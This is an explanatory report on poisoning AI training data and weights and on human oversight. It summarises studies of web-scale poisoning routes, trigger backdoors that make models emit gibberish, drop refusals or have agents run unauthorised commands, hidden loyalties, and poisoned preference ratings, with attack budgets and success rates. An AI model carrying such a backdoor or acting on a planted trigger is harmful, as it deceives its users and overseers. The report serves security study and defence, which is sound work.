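# Tampering with AI training data and model weights, and human oversight as a safeguard

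## What it means for a model or its data to be compromised

An AI model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label. The output depends mostly on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. A training program sets the weights by running the model on many examples, called the training data, and adjusting the weights a little each time until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone who changes the data before training, or the weights afterwards, can change how the model behaves. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, makes this point about data, but it also applies to weights. An accidental change to either can have the same effect.

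Tests before release catch some of these changes. For the rest, organisations rely on human oversight, meaning people who monitor the deployed system and have the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. What these people can notice depends on what was changed and at which stage.

### From collected text to a running model

A hypothetical haulage company wants a model that reads suppliers' invoices and marks each one "pay" or "hold". It downloads a language model that another firm trained, adapts it with its own records, and runs it on its own server.

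That model was first trained on text, most of it from the web and far more than anyone could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights. At this stage, a person can alter the data without any access to the developer, by publishing or editing pages that the developer will later collect, or by buying a lapsed web domain that a published dataset still lists.

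Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model learns to predict the next token of the collected text. Outsiders have little influence over this stage, but an employee, intruder or outside contractor who controls the training code or the machines has a great deal. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates only the random choices made during training, yet lowers accuracy on categories the attacker picks.

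The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Chatbot developers typically use sample answers written by people, then people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. The haulage company uses 40,000 old invoices, each with the decision its accounts staff made. Anyone who writes, rates or labels such examples can alter them, and people who only supply them can do so to a degree. A supplier sends in invoices but does not decide how the staff label them. An attacker in that position would attempt clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples that someone else labels.

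When training ends, the weights are stored in a file. An attacker with write access to wherever the company stores that file can change them. An attacker can also put a tampered copy on a public site, from which the company then downloads it. The file can also carry ordinary malicious code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns of model packages that run such code as soon as a user loads them. Loading also exposes the weights themselves, because the server copies them into memory, and whoever controls the server or its loading software can change them during the copying.

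People who send inputs to a deployed model may have no other access to it, and their inputs normally don't change its weights. A malicious instruction hidden in a document, for example, can mislead a language model without altering its training data or weights. But some systems keep learning from what users send. The early real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues list are all of this type: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and doctored samples sent to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, but it names no victim in its short case study.

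### Integrity, and what it is not

Data or a model has integrity if it has not been changed without authorisation or by error. Integrity is one of the three classic goals of information security, along with confidentiality and availability (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events*).

In an essay on AI integrity, Banerjee describes confidentiality for AI as keeping weights, training data and private algorithms from thieves. Someone who copies the haulage company's weights harms the company, but its model still sorts invoices as before. Availability means that the system is there when people need it. When a server is down, it produces nothing and everybody notices. A system that has lost integrity, by contrast, can keep producing outputs on time and in the usual format, with some of them wrong. These goals are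 related, because an attacker who has stolen the weights can study them to prepare a stronger attack.

Definitions of data integrity differ on whether it includes the trustworthiness of the source. The IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry quotes an industrial standard under which the term covers unauthorised or accidental changes to data values, but not whether the source deserves trust. By that standard, a web page full of planted falsehoods has integrity as long as the developer downloads it without error. The US intelligence community's definition, which the NSA guidance adopts, also covers provenance, the record of where data came from. Only this wider definition covers poisoning at the source. A checksum, a short code computed from a file to show whether it has changed, tests integrity only in the narrower sense. It can confirm that the file matches what the publisher released, but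 not that the publisher's copy was clean.

NIST's taxonomy also uses the term "integrity violation" for an attack that forces a system to produce outputs that suit the attacker. The term refers to the attack's effect on the outputs, whereas integrity as used above is a property of the data and the weights.

### Three effects on outputs

The least targeted result is general degradation, in which the model gets worse at everything. In an early example that Vassilev and colleagues give, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate messages, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate ones. Such damage usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures. The taxonomy classifies it under availability because a model nobody can rely on is unusable, although the cause is a change to the data.

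A model with a targeted false belief or bias works well except on a subject the attacker chose. For example, it might give a wrong fact about one medicine or approve every invoice from one supplier. Anyone who raises the subject gets the altered answer, even if the input contains no special trigger.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Gu and colleagues created the first poisoning-based backdoor in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and it can make the model drop its usual refusals. NIST's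 glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users don't become suspicious.

Real cases may not fit neatly into these categories. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places models that covertly serve a particular person or organisation on a scale. At one end, a narrow trigger sets off the behaviour. At the other, the behaviour has no fixed trigger and depends on the model's continuous assessment of the context, which puts it somewhere between a backdoor and a bias.

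| Point of entry | Access needed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Ability to publish or edit pages, or to buy a lapsed domain | Targeted false belief or bias; backdoor |
| Training code and machines | Employee, intruder or outside contractor | Any of the three |
| Fine-tuning examples and ratings | A role in writing, labelling or supplying them | Targeted bias; backdoor |
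| Stored weights | Write access to the file, or a tampered copy that others download | Backdoor or targeted bias; degradation if the change is crude or accidental |
| Loading into memory | Control of the server or loading software (none, for a hardware fault) | Any of the three; malicious code on the server |
| Live use, where the system keeps learning | An ordinary user's access | Degradation; targeted errors |

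### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

Suppose a dishonest contractor slips 200 invoices into the haulage company's 40,000. Each has the same odd mark in its layout and the label "pay", although many are for money that nobody owes. Training favours whatever rule fits the examples, so the model still learns to compare the bill with the order for ordinary invoices. It also learns to label marked invoices "pay", because the mark is the only thing that always goes with that label in the 200 added invoices. The two rules rarely conflict, because ordinary invoices do not have the mark.

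The company tests the model on 10,000 invoices that it kept out of training. The model gets 97 per cent right, making 300 errors, and a model that had not been tampered with would have scored the same. If the mark appears by chance on one invoice in ten million, the probability that the test set contains any marked invoices is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000, or about 0.1 per cent. A single marked invoice would add at most one error to the 300. A test set a hundred times larger would raise the probability only to about 10 per cent. The attack success rate, which is the share of marked invoices on which the model shows the planted behaviour, might still be 99 per cent, but only somebody who knows the mark can measure it.

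A bias towards one supplier is easier to find than the backdoor. If 50 of the test invoices come from that supplier, an analyst who breaks the results down by supplier has a fair chance of seeing the bias, but the analyst doesn't know which breakdown would reveal the backdoor.

The numbers are invented, but researchers have built models with the same property. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that developers can already train open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to have hidden loyalties that testing from the outside does not detect. These models are proofs of concept rather than attacks found in the wild.

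### Attack or accident

A model or its data can be compromised by accident. A clerk might file three months of disputed invoices as paid, and the next round of fine-tuning would teach the model to pay disputed invoices. An update to the order system might switch a column from miles to kilometres without notice to the model's operators. A memory fault can flip one bit of a weight and turn a small number into an enormous one.

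Security documents tend to set aside flaws that arise without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues leave them out of scope, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which matches its list of risks to their taxonomy, marks low-quality data as "not an intentional attack". This makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but it is less useful to an overseer, who sees a wrong output first and learns the cause later, if at all.

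As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance says that gradual change is probably data drift, the ordinary process by which live inputs come to differ from the training data, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely an attack. This test seems weak. The same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change is abrupt. An attacker could also work slowly, and a backdoor doesn't affect measured performance until someone uses it.

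Even after users notice odd behaviour in a model, it can be hard to tell whether someone planted it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to information the model had about its own origins. That may well be right, but users would have seen much the same behaviour if the developer had planted it. The problem also arises in theory. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose result the NIST taxonomy reports, showed that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

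The distinction still matters after someone has stopped the system. If a clerk mislabeled the data, correcting the labels fixes the problem, but an attacker may still have access and may also have altered earlier versions.

### The people around the system

Human oversight is now a legal duty for some AI systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group drew up in 2019, name three approaches to it. With a human in the loop, a person decides each case. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, gives the example of a pilot who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human in command, people further from the system's operation decide whether it runs at all.

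At the haulage company, the people overseeing the model might be a clerk who approves every payment, a supervisor who monitors daily totals, and a finance director who can withdraw the model. All three would soon see signs of a general decline in the model's performance. But only the clerk sees the marked invoice, which the model has already labelled "pay", and the clerk will catch it only by comparing it with the order. The supervisor sees totals in which it is one payment among thousands, and the director has a test report with a score of 97 per cent.

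National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* recommends that operators evaluate outputs rather than take them at face value, and that supervisors have structured points at which to intervene, because passive monitoring is not enough. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues, about the US Department of Defense, that the loop is no longer a useful concept now that systems are more complex. In this view, placing a person in or on the loop mostly reassures people that humans are ultimately accountable. The terms still help describe a person's position, but they leave out how much that person can see and how long they have to look. For example, a clerk who clears 600 invoices in an eight-hour day is in the loop by any of these definitions, but has only 48 seconds for each invoice.

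## Poisoned pretraining data

Neither the haulage company nor the firm that pretrained its model has read most of the web text the model was trained on. An outsider's text can change how the invoice model behaves only if a crawler (a program that copies web pages) collects it, the developer's filters let it through, and training turns it into a behaviour that later training doesn't erase. Researchers have measured each step, but mostly in separate experiments.

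### Getting text into a dataset

Most early poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

One attack exploits the fact that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, not collections of pictures. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and whoever buys one decides which picture later users receive. In 2023, a buyer could have gained control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries for 60 dollars. Researchers bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they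 counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other way is to edit Wikipedia, a common source of text for language models. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever a page contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found the timing of the copying predictable enough that they estimated well-timed edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5 per cent of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

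They also proposed defences. Wikipedia could copy pages in random order, or hold each snapshot back until moderators have had time to correct it. Image datasets could publish a checksum for every picture, and six of them now do. Checking downloads against the checksums stops the attack on lapsed domains completely, but it can also discard harmless pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although many had probably only been resized or saved in a new format.

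Most pretraining text comes from neither source but from ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted under such a page would end up in a training set. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they put test comments into stored copies of crawled pages and ran the copies through the filters of an open dataset. Their estimate is a product of three numbers:

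- 3.4 per cent of some 182,000 sampled pages had a comment section
- 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived the step that strips a page down to plain text
- 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for layout, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives a rate of 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. This rate is likely to be high in that it counts every page with a comment section, when Graf and colleagues separately found that fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account. But an attacker could achieve a higher rate by skipping pages that have no comments. The estimate also relies on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use others.

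These filters check whether a page reads like decent English, but not whether it is true. One test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed all of them.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison far better than others. In tests by Graf and colleagues, planted gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, while planted claims that one company's product beats another's survived in 65.3 per cent. In attacks that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer usually survived, but the trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent of documents, which would break the link between them.

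### How training ties a trigger to a response

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, the error, or loss, is −log p. The training program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, a change called a gradient update.

Suppose a poisoned document contains a trigger followed by a response the attacker chose. Before training on it, the model might give the first token of the response a probability of one in 100,000, for a loss of about 11.5. Each update on such a document makes the response more likely after the trigger. Once the token's probability reaches 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and further examples change the model little.

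As with the marked invoices, ordinary examples seldom contradict the planted rule, which may be why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little. If so, a false claim about a common subject should be harder to plant, because training on the many accurate documents about that subject would counteract it.

### Souly and colleagues: 250 documents

Researchers used to state the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. If an attack needed a fixed percentage, an attacker would need more poisoned text for a larger model, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), using what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to then.

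They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier work had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

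The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N). If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is visibly degraded at that point.

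The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The threshold for this attack therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The result was much the same for both, although the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

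In a second set of experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing open model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples behind a single update. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, which fits the account of gradient updates above.

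### Clean training afterwards, and the fine-tuning experiments

Once the German-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tested only three mixtures, so they drew no general rule.

They then poisoned the fine-tuning stage instead, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, while the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made almost no difference. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service, behaved similarly. In the German-switching version, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought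 the attack success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

For those last runs they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

At any fixed success rate, the formula implies that an attack on a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples than an attack on one of 1,000. The formula is a rough guide at best. It predicts an 80 per cent success rate on the smallest dataset with about 32 poisoned examples, fewer than were needed in the actual runs, and Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would also fit.

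The learning rate and the order of the training examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 per cent attack success rate from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and at 100 the attack success rate was below 30 per cent. In the open model it dropped almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted and could choose examples that contradicted it. A developer usually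 does not know, and other researchers have built backdoors that survive safety training. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

### Hu and colleagues: from gibberish to actions

Gibberish is a nuisance, and any user would notice it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) run a command its user had not authorised.

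The researchers trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1 per cent of that text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, training it first on sample answers, then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally on tasks whose results a program can check.

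They compared two types of trigger. The first was a rare string, a sequence of characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The second was an ordinary string that could appear without the attacker's involvement. It was a file path containing a particular company's name, and that company's staff might type the path in a routine request.

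Their main measure, Pass@32, counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of the model's 32 tries contains the unauthorised command. The single-try rate is the share of all tries that contain it. The table shows the mean of each measure over three runs after the last stage of training, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Pass@32 (per cent) | Single try (per cent) |
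|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |

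Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but the single-try rate, which is much lower, is more useful to somebody watching a single session.

The two rates also show that the attack works unevenly across prompts. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, the single-try rate was 3.96 per cent. If every try on every prompt had that chance, Pass@32 would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32, or about 73 per cent, but it was 20 per cent. The model must have produced the command repeatedly on some prompts and never on most of the others, so even a tester who knows the trigger could easily miss the attack by trying only a handful of prompts.

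The timing of a test also matters, because a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the problem. With the ordinary string, the largest model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2 per cent straight after pretraining and 92.0 per cent after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, then changed little in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model does not yet know the conversation format agents use, and that fine-tuning teaches it the format, which brings out the backdoor.

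The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which the agent encounters the trigger and issues the command. The others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. The table shows results for the prose documents. With the imitated conversations, the largest model reached only 3.2 per cent on the ordinary string and 0.0 per cent on the rare one. The researchers suggest that the prose documents teach the model a supposed fact, which clean training never contradicts. This makes filtering more difficult, because prose is harder to search for than transcripts in a chat format.

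The controls on clean inputs were mostly convincing. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests after any stage of the clean training. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks, they produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of tries. Poisoning did not affect general ability. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

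The test prompts for the ordinary string were all requests to set something up, and the planted command was a plausible response to them. The researchers had removed such requests from the rare-string tests because they might set off the behaviour on their own. Hu and colleagues describe no control that used the same set-up requests with another company's path. The company name may therefore not account for the whole 92.7 per cent, and the comparison with 10.5 per cent involves different kinds of request as well as different triggers.

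### Comparing the budgets

Hu and colleagues' main experiments poisoned 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. That is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

The lowest poisoning rate at which the command still appeared was 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. That is close to the amount used in the gibberish attack, but the effect was far weaker. In a single run of the largest model with the rare string, Pass@32 was 1.4 per cent (14 of 1,000 prompts) and the single-try rate was 0.07 per cent. The command did not appear on the same tasks without the trigger. A run with twenty times as many poisoned documents had a lower Pass@32 of 0.8 per cent, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

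Hu and colleagues also made five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, and the command never appeared after the clean training. This does not refute Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth or so of the earlier budget, and the planted behaviour also had to survive far more training. But it does mean that the figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one kind of document, and is not a general threshold.

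### False claims that need no trigger

Poisoning can also make a model give wrong answers about a subject to everyone who asks. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation, which would be one million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. The resulting models gave more harmful medical answers than clean ones. Their scores on the usual medical benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no reason to reject a poisoned one.

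Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. It picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags those that the graph does not support. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Its main strength is that it works without anyone knowing whether or how the model was poisoned. The clerk at the haulage company who compares an invoice with the order is likewise using a record that the model did not produce. The method depends on the quality of that record, though, and few subjects are as well documented as drugs and diseases.

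Graf and colleagues planted milder claims, that one of two rival companies is better than the other, and measured how often a model then preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1 per cent of tokens raised that rate by 19 percentage points after pretraining, and 2.6 points of the increase remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Their smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

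Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their main experiments, where larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The two studies differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to isolate. Hu and colleagues planted a command with a trigger and counted how often it appeared, while the other study planted an opinion with no trigger and compared probabilities. The trend in Hu and colleagues' work is also less firm than their main results suggest. In single runs with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, Pass@32 was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest.

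### Do the results carry over to commercial models?

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets give the attacker more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, the largest commercial systems, to be at least as vulnerable as their own. Both inferences extrapolate well beyond the models tested. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has 13 billion weights, and the largest that went through full training as an agent has 4 billion. Frontier models are orders of magnitude larger, and Hu and colleagues say they could not afford to test at that scale.

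The behaviours were also simple. A model can learn gibberish, a change of language or one fixed command as a short association. A more ambitious attacker might want a coding agent to insert flaws suited to each program it edits. Neither team tested such an attack, which may need more data.

Both teams also assumed random placement, spreading the poisoned documents throughout the training text in their main experiments. Real planted text might arrive in a cluster, or early enough for a long stretch of clean training to follow. Many developers also add a stage of carefully chosen text near the end of pretraining, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor. In the fine-tuning experiments, training on clean data after the poison nearly removed the backdoor, which suggests that order could matter a good deal.

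Both teams put their documents straight into the training data, so their counts include only documents that have already got past any filtering. The number an attacker would have to plant depends on filters that commercial developers mostly don't disclose. Rewriting would probably destroy the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, judging by the 1.2 per cent that survived in Graf and colleagues' test. Prose documents like Hu and colleagues' would probably survive more often, though nobody has run them through such a pipeline.

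A developer should not count on the size of a dataset for protection, because dilution consistently did little against a rare trigger in the experiments. However, the popular claim that 250 web pages could compromise any commercial model remains unproven.

None of these studies identifies a confirmed case in which planted web text changed the behaviour of a commercial model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures, and the one suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. That search covered only one method of attack and is now several years old. In 2026, Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both reviewed earlier work on poisoning and cited only experiments. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because a poisoned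 model can pass ordinary tests.

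## Poisoned fine-tuning data and human feedback

Text planted on the web has to get past a crawler and several filters, and then makes up only a tiny part of the training data. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, so each example has more influence, though fewer people can write to them. The haulage company's dataset has 40,000 invoices, which only its accounts staff and a contractor can label. Training often passes over the same examples several times, and little clean training may follow to weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, so a few dozen can be enough to poison a model.

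### Who can write to the data

Many developers buy sample answers and ratings from contractors. In a public ratings dataset used in much of this research, the same worker wrote each prompt and chose the better of two answers, so a dishonest worker would have controlled both. It is less clear how easily an attacker could get such a job. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers poisoned ratings for image generators, treats access to the workforce as an assumption that nobody can verify.

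Developers also download other people's datasets, and they tend to keep the ones that raise benchmark scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10 per cent of the rated pairs favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. Both models trained on the pairs showed more of this stance, but their benchmark scores still rose, so a developer who judged the dataset by those scores would have kept it.

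Another model may write the sample answers or do the rating, and whoever controls that model then controls the data. Some providers also retrain their chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which anyone with an account can give.

### How ratings become behaviour

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. For each pair, the training loss is

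−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model already scores a polite refusal two points above a harmful answer. If the rater chose the refusal, the loss is about 0.13 and the weights hardly change. If a dishonest rater chose the harmful answer, the loss is about 2.13 and the update moves the two scores closer together. When the dishonest rater chooses harmful answers only on prompts that contain a trigger, the reward model can learn to reverse its scores for those prompts alone.

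The main model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At this stage the attacker can't choose what the main model writes, so a false rating has an effect only if the model happens to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt, which the corrupted score can then reinforce.

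Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the main model's probability of giving the chosen answer and lowers its probability of giving the rejected one, relative to a copy of the model saved before this training. A false rating therefore affects the main model directly.

### How many false ratings an attack needs

Rando and Tramèr (2023) were the first to measure this kind of backdoor, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They took about 42,500 public ratings of which answer was less harmful, added a secret word to some of the prompts, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers for those prompts. They wanted a model that would comply with any harmful request containing the word.

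The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoned data, a version with 7 billion weights agreed with the human choice on 73 per cent of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the secret word. When 0.5 per cent of the ratings (212 pairs) were poisoned, agreement fell to 42.5 per cent on prompts with the word but stayed at about 74 per cent on ordinary prompts, so the usual accuracy test would not have detected the corruption.

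The backdoor reached the final chat model only when about 5 per cent of the ratings (roughly 2,100 pairs) were false. This threshold was the same for models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Three per cent was enough if the reinforcement stage ran twice as long, or if the attacker poisoned prompts on only one harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr thought 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker, although they assumed that nobody checks the ratings.

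Later work suggests that even 5 per cent may not be enough by itself. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the sample answers and the ratings separately and then together, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Their 24,500 sample answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Altering 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time, but RLHF or DPO with clean ratings afterwards cut its success rate to nearly zero. Falsifying 5 per cent of the ratings, without altering the sample answers, had almost no effect through RLHF. The two attacks together largely succeeded in the bigger models but not in the smallest.

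This may explain part of the 2023 result, because Rando and Tramèr had, for simplicity, also put their poisoned examples into the earlier fine-tuning stage. They state that the attack works without this step, but Sanderson and colleagues' near-zero figure gives some reason to doubt that, even if the models and triggers differed.

DPO was much easier to poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the ratings planted a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. The table shows Sanderson and colleagues' measurements for their smallest model.

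| Refusals altered (per cent) | Ratings swapped (per cent) | Attack success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 92.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60.8 |

They describe the second and third rows as the same total budget, split differently, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used all the ratings that Rando and Tramèr had used, the second row involves some 640 altered examples and the third only about 450. Splitting the attack would then have required fewer altered examples, as well as being slightly more effective. A developer who tests each stage separately could find both harmless and still release a model with a working backdoor.

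When a program can check answers, as in many mathematics and coding tasks, developers can reward correct answers directly, without using ratings. Sanderson and colleagues regard this method as essentially immune to false ratings. It does not help with questions of tone or harm, where developers most need human judgement.

### Ratings from ordinary users

A chatbot user has less control than a contractor, because the user can't write the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and ratings alone would be enough to poison a model. Their simulated attacker prompted a model to produce either a true or a false statement, and upvoted the false ones. They mixed 200 such ratings into a training set of 2,000 and retrained a model with 7 billion weights.

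When the model was asked afterwards to choose between two statements about an invented animal, it picked the false one 51 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5 per cent. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. When 100 poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73 per cent. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

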